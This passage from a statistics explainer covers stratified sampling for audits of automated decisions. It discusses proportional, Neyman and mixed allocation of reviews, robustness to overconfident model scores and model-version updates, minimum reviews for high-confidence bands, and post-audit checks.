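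A model update can change the share of cases above a fixed cut-off in more than one way. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several models review scientific papers and give each one a rating and a percentile. Claude Opus 4.6 switched from a rating of 2 to 3 at its own 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions switched between the 52nd and 58th. Two versions of Gemini switched at almost the same point, the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but one placed the median paper at 75 and the other at 56.5. In both families, the same rating covered a different share of the papers after the update.

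Equal-count bands still work after such shifts if the auditor redraws them from the new scores, provided the new version still ranks the cases well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes updates that change the order of the scores from those that make the scores too coarse to use. In one of its tests, a model gave the same score to 93% of the items. With scores like these, nearly all the cases would fall into one band, and no choice of boundaries could separate them.

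A model update can also make past reviews misleading. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied cases that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. The old model's low confidence only partly explained where these new errors occurred. Some will therefore be among the decisions that used to be the safest, where an allocation based on the old model's record samples the smallest share of cases.

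If the organisation changes models during an audit period, the auditor may have scores from both versions. Even if each version ranks its own cases perfectly, a single ranking of all the cases by score would be wrong when a score of 0.97 means a 3% error rate for one version and 10% for the other.

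## What protects an audit against a wrong allocation?

Before an audit, nobody can tell whether the scores are as misleading as the overconfident ones in the running example, which left band A with only 166 of 1,000 reviews. But the auditor can choose a plan that limits the damage if the scores are that misleading. Proportional allocation is the safest choice when the auditor knows nothing about the S_h. Allocating only some of the reviews proportionally keeps part of this protection.

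### When the auditor knows nothing about the S_h

A right-or-wrong outcome cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. If the auditor knows nothing else, the worst case is that every band is at this limit:

worst-case variance = 0.25 × sum over bands of W_h² / n_h

This is the usual variance formula with the same S_h in every band, so Neyman's derivation gives n_h proportional to W_h. The worst-case variance is then 0.25 / n. For 1,000 reviews in the running example, the worst-case standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 under equal allocation and 2.8 under the allocation based on the overconfident scores.

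The same sum appears in Hoeffding's inequality, the earlier bound on large misses. One review in band h can change the estimate by at most W_h/n_h, and the inequality depends on the squares of these amounts, added up over all reviews. The n_h reviews in band h together contribute n_h × (W_h/n_h)² = W_h²/n_h, so for any margin ε

probability of missing by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε² / (sum over bands of W_h² / n_h))

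Proportional allocation minimizes the sum and therefore the bound. The 95% margin is 4.3 points under proportional allocation and 7.6 under the overconfident one. In the simulated audits by Choi and colleagues, large misses were rarer than the bound allows. Guaranteeing a one-point margin this way would take about 18,400 reviews, so the inequality is more useful for comparing plans than for choosing a sample size.

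Proportional allocation is the only fixed allocation that is safe in every case. Mambelli, Rozza and Motta (2026), in *Screen Before You Add*, prove that for any other allocation, there are data for which simple random sampling is more precise. In an audit, this happens when all bands have the same error rate. Proportional allocation then has the same variance as simple random sampling, apart from a tiny correction, and every other allocation has more. If the rate were 2.51% in every band, the overconfident allocation would have a standard error of 0.87 points, compared with 0.49 for proportional allocation. Kumar and Raj warn that equal allocation isn't guaranteed to do as well as simple random sampling either. *Simulation Model Calibration with Dynamic Stratification and Adaptive Sampling* (2024) gives similar advice for computer simulations, where an analyst can be more confident of some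 gain from proportional allocation than from an estimated optimum.

If reviews take different amounts of time, the allocation with the smallest worst-case variance for a fixed number of minutes has n_h proportional to W_h / √c_h. *Cost Issue in Estimation of Proportion in a Finite Population Divided* (2019) studies this kind of problem for two strata and a limited budget. Its allocation needs no preliminary sample, and in one example its worst-case variance was up to 30% lower than that of a simple random sample. With the review times used earlier, from 4 minutes in bands A and B to 16 in D, the W_h / √c_h allocation would have a worst-case variance only 3% lower than proportional allocation.

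The answer changes if the auditor wants to limit the ratio between the plan's variance and the smallest variance possible for the true S_h. This ratio is largest when only the band with the fewest reviews varies, since the best plan would put all the reviews there. Equal allocation then has the smallest worst-case ratio, which is 4 for four bands. Proportional allocation has a worst-case ratio of 50, reached when only band D varies. *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable* (2025) has worst-case results that favour equal or nearly equal sample sizes in a related kind of sampling. But an auditor who wants to avoid large errors in the overall rate has little reason to worry about the case where only band D varies, because the band holds only 2% of the cases, which keeps the standard error to at most 0.22 points.

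Proportional allocation is safer than optimal allocation but can be less precise. Mozer and colleagues found that, in their best cases, optimal allocation reduced the variance by only 5% to 10% compared with proportional allocation, and they consider proportional allocation a reasonable default when nobody has estimated the spreads beforehand. In the running example, the reduction is 36%, large enough to make a compromise between the two worth considering.

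### Mixing two allocations

Suppose the auditor allocates a fraction g of the reviews proportionally and the rest by the scores. Each band then gets at least g × n × W_h reviews, so

variance ≤ sum over bands of W_h² S_h² / (g n W_h) = (1/g) × sum over bands of W_h S_h² / n

The last sum, divided by n, is the variance under proportional allocation. The variance of a mix is therefore at most 1/g times that, even if the auditor spends all the other reviews on a single band. By the same argument, it is at most 1/(1 − g) times the variance of the score-based plan. With a half-and-half mix, the variance is at most twice that of the better plan.

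The next table gives the standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 reviews. In the first column of results, the auditor knows the true S_h and mixes proportional allocation with Neyman allocation. In the other two, the auditor has only the overconfident scores.

| Share allocated proportionally | S_h known, band A at 0.5% | Overconfident scores, band A at 0.5% | Overconfident scores, band A at 2% |
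|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.799 |
| One quarter | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.625 |
| Half | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.554 |
| Three quarters | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.530 |
| All | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.567 |

With the overconfident scores and band A at 2%, a half-and-half mix lowers the standard error from 0.799 to 0.554, well below the guaranteed maximum of 0.80. If the S_h are known exactly, the same mix raises the standard error only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.392.

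With the overconfident scores, the half-and-half mix does better than either of the plans it combines. If band A's error rate is 2%, it should ideally get 586 reviews. It gets 166 under the score-based plan, 700 under proportional allocation, and 433 under the mix, which still leaves enough reviews for the other bands. This is partly luck, because if both plans had given too few reviews to the same band, the mix would have too, although the bound would still hold.

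Softening the scores also moves the allocation towards the proportional one, but without a comparable guarantee. A score of exactly 1 stays at 1 however much the auditor softens it, so a band full of such scores would still appear to have no variation. Averaging a learned allocation with a score-based one has the same weakness, because both can assign too little effort to band A.

### Choosing the mix

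INSEE, the French statistics office, often uses a half-and-half mix of proportional and Neyman allocation in its business surveys. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, 2018, in Statistics Canada's journal) looks for a less arbitrary mix. Its method relies on the variance being nearly flat close to the Neyman allocation. In the loss formula, the excess variance depends on the squares of the deviations from that allocation, so small deviations add very little to it. In the running example with known S_h, allocating a quarter of the reviews proportionally raises the variance by 2%, half by 9%, three quarters by 24% and all of them by 56%.

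Rebecq and Merly-Alpa want to stay in the flat region while keeping the sampling weights as equal as possible. A unit's weight is the number of population units it represents. They choose the allocation that minimizes the spread of the weights plus a constant λ times the distance from the Neyman allocation. As λ increases, the chosen allocation moves towards the Neyman allocation, and the variance falls steeply, then levels off. They choose the λ at the bend in this curve, where its second derivative is largest. If the bend is hard to locate, they advise choosing a slightly larger λ to be sure of reaching the flat part.

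They tried this on a register of 102,172 French industrial firms with up to 100 employees, divided into 88 strata by industry and size. They wanted to estimate total turnover from a sample of 1,000 firms. They placed the bend at a 64.4% proportional mix. In the stratum of food manufacturers with 20 to 49 employees, this meant sampling 69 firms, compared with 18 under proportional allocation and 162 under Neyman allocation.

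They also calculated how well each sample would estimate the number of firms in the Paris region, which is uncorrelated with turnover. The table gives both standard errors relative to those under proportional allocation.

| Allocation | Total turnover | Firms in the Paris region |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mix at the bend (64.4% proportional) | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Half-and-half mix | 0.46 | 1.15 |
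| Neyman | 0.40 | 1.67 |

The mix at the bend gives about four fifths of the possible reduction in the standard error for turnover. It adds only 8% to the standard error for location, whereas Neyman allocation adds 67%. An auditor with misleading scores is in a similar position to someone who designs a sample around turnover and then measures location. But the curve is less flat here than in the running example, and at the bend the variance for turnover is still 63% higher than under Neyman allocation.

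Rebecq and Merly-Alpa could calculate the curve because the register contained every firm's turnover. An auditor would have to calculate it from estimated S_h, and the bend does not measure how wrong those estimates may be. An auditor who doubts them has reason to choose a more proportional mix than the curve indicates.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) addresses this doubt with robust active inference, the method mentioned earlier, which moves between uniform and uncertainty-based sampling depending on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The result is never worse than with uniform sampling. That is a modest standard for an auditor with useful confidence bands, since a proportional sample from the bands usually does better than uniform sampling.

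### A floor for the most confident band

Most of the damage in the running example comes from band A, so the auditor can also protect that band alone by setting a minimum number of reviews. Let u be the largest error rate in band A that the auditor is unwilling to rule out, and let t be the largest standard error that the auditor would accept from this band if the rate really were u. Then

n_A ≥ W_A² × u(1 − u) / t²

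Past reviews can help set u. Suppose 150 earlier reviews of band A found no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the auditor can't confidently rule out 2%. With u = 2% and t = 0.5 percentage points, the floor is about 384 reviews, or 0.55% of the cases in the band.

If the auditor uses the overconfident scores to allocate the other 616 reviews, band B gets 246, C gets 268 and D gets 102. The standard error is 0.380 points if band A's true rate is 0.5% and 0.575 if it is 2%, compared with 0.454 and 0.799 without the floor. This method gives a group its floor if Neyman's rule would give it less, then uses the rule to divide the remaining reviews among the other groups. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* that this is the best way to combine floors with Neyman's rule if the predictions are exact.

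An auditor could also set an upper limit on the error rate in every band and allocate by the largest S_h those limits allow. This minimises the worst-case variance within the limits, for the same reason that proportional allocation does when the limit is 50% everywhere. With limits of 2%, 5%, 18% and 40%, the plan is 538, 239, 169 and 54 reviews. Its standard error is 0.387 points if band A's error rate is 0.5% and 0.532 points if the rate is 2%. The standard error cannot exceed 0.576 points as long as every band's true error rate is within its limit.

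Mambelli and colleagues combine limits with mixing. They want to know whether a new model would improve a group of existing ones, while running it on as few cases as possible. They know the range in which each case's contribution must fall, so they allocate half of the sample in proportion to stratum size and half in proportion to stratum size times the width of that range. For strata of equal size, they prove that the mix's error bound is no larger than that of proportional allocation and at most √2 times that of allocation based on ranges alone.

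### A mixed allocation in label audits

Lin and colleagues tested a mix in October 2026 on a task much like auditing automatic decisions, namely estimating what share of a dataset's labels are wrong. Their main data were 33,403 wildlife records from camera traps in Kenya, collected for a scheme that pays landowners according to the species found on their land. They grouped the records by label and chose a group for each review with probability

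0.3 × M_h / (sum of M_h) + 0.7 × M_h S_h / (sum of M_h S_h)

where M_h is the number of unreviewed records in group h and S_h is the predicted standard deviation. They started by predicting a 50% error rate in every group, which makes the first choice proportional, and updated the predictions after each review.

Changing the plan during an audit can bias a pooled estimate, as happens when an auditor reuses a pilot. Lin and colleagues avoid this by weighting each review according to its chance of selection at the time. Their confidence intervals also remain valid if the auditor checks them after every review and stops once they are narrow enough.

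The table gives the median number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points with 95.5% confidence. Both designs use the same predictions and the same kind of interval, and differ only in how they choose the next record.

| Dataset | Mixed allocation | Uniform sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 26% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10N) | 790 | 980 | 19% |
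| Photographs (ReImageNet) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 9% |
| Words in news articles (CleanCoNLL) | 281 | 293 | 4% |

Lin and colleagues also varied the proportional share from 5% to 100%. Their usual 30% was the best choice on CIFAR-10N and within 22 reviews of the best on the Kenyan records and ReImageNet. On CleanCoNLL, about 70% was best. Only 1.2% of its labels are wrong, so it is the closest of the four to an audit of rare errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that early estimates can concentrate reviews too strongly in such data. The result comes from short audits and may not hold for one with 1,000 reviews.

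They then deliberately distorted the predictions for the Kenyan records. Mild overconfidence turned a predicted error rate of 10% into 1.2%, and strong overconfidence turned it into 0.015%. In other tests, they reversed the ranking of the groups by predicted variation. Uniform sampling also needed more reviews in these tests, because the intervals use the predictions too.

| Predictions | Mixed allocation | Uniform sampling |
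|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 603 | 814 |
| Mildly overconfident | 787 | 854 |
| Strongly overconfident | 1,260 | 883 |
| Ranking reversed for the first 100 reviews | 1,085 | 924 |
| Ranking reversed throughout | 4,441 | 1,775 |

Strong overconfidence made the mixed allocation 43% slower than uniform sampling, even though the groups were still in the right order. Underconfident predictions left the saving at 26%. When the ranking was reversed throughout, the mixed allocation needed 2.5 times as many reviews as uniform sampling, and 35 of the 100 simulated audits failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews. A proportional share of 30% gives fairly weak protection, limiting the variance to about 3.3 times that of proportional sampling. An auditor who seriously distrusts the scores should use a larger share.

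### Checking the plan after the audit

After the reviews, the auditor can compare the planned S_h with the observed values. Suppose the audit based on the overconfident scores finds about as many errors as the true rates imply.

| Band | Reviews | Errors expected from the scores | Errors found | Planned S_h | Observed S_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 166 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.077 |
| B | 333 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
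| C | 363 | 29 | 44 | 0.271 | 0.326 |
| D | 138 | 30 | 41 | 0.414 | 0.457 |

If the scores were right, band B would produce ten or more errors only about 0.2% of the time, so the auditor has good evidence that the scores are overconfident. The evidence from band A is weaker, because correct scores would still produce at least one error there about 3% of the time. But band A matters most for the allocation, and its observed S_h is more than five times the planned value, by far the largest ratio of any band.

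In 44% of such audits, the reviewers would find no errors in band A, and its planned and observed S_h would seem to agree. But 166 reviews without an error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. So although the comparison can reveal a bad plan, agreement doesn't confirm that the plan is good, and the auditor should keep a floor for band A even after several clean audits.

The auditor should calculate the standard error from the observed S_h. In this example it is 0.49 percentage points, compared with the planned 0.19. The observed error rates, with the half-count adjustment, give an allocation of 485, 256, 192 and 67 reviews for the next audit. If the model and its cases stay the same, the variance will be about 2% above the minimum.

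A poor allocation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, so the weights in the finished audit should stay as they are. The one error in band A counts as 422 wrong decisions because 166 reviews represent 70,000 cases. The weight has to match the number of reviews the auditor actually did, even though the same error would have counted as only 168 under Neyman allocation with the true S_h. Changing the weights in response to the results would introduce a bias. For example, if the auditor counted every error in band A as 168 wrong decisions, the expected estimate would fall from 2.51% to 2.30%.

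If an auditor adds reviews to band A because of the surprise and pools them with the original 166, this can cause the same bias as reusing a pilot. An auditor who can't wait for the next audit should treat the original reviews as a pilot, draw new random reviews from every band, and use the formula that counts the pilot reviews exactly.
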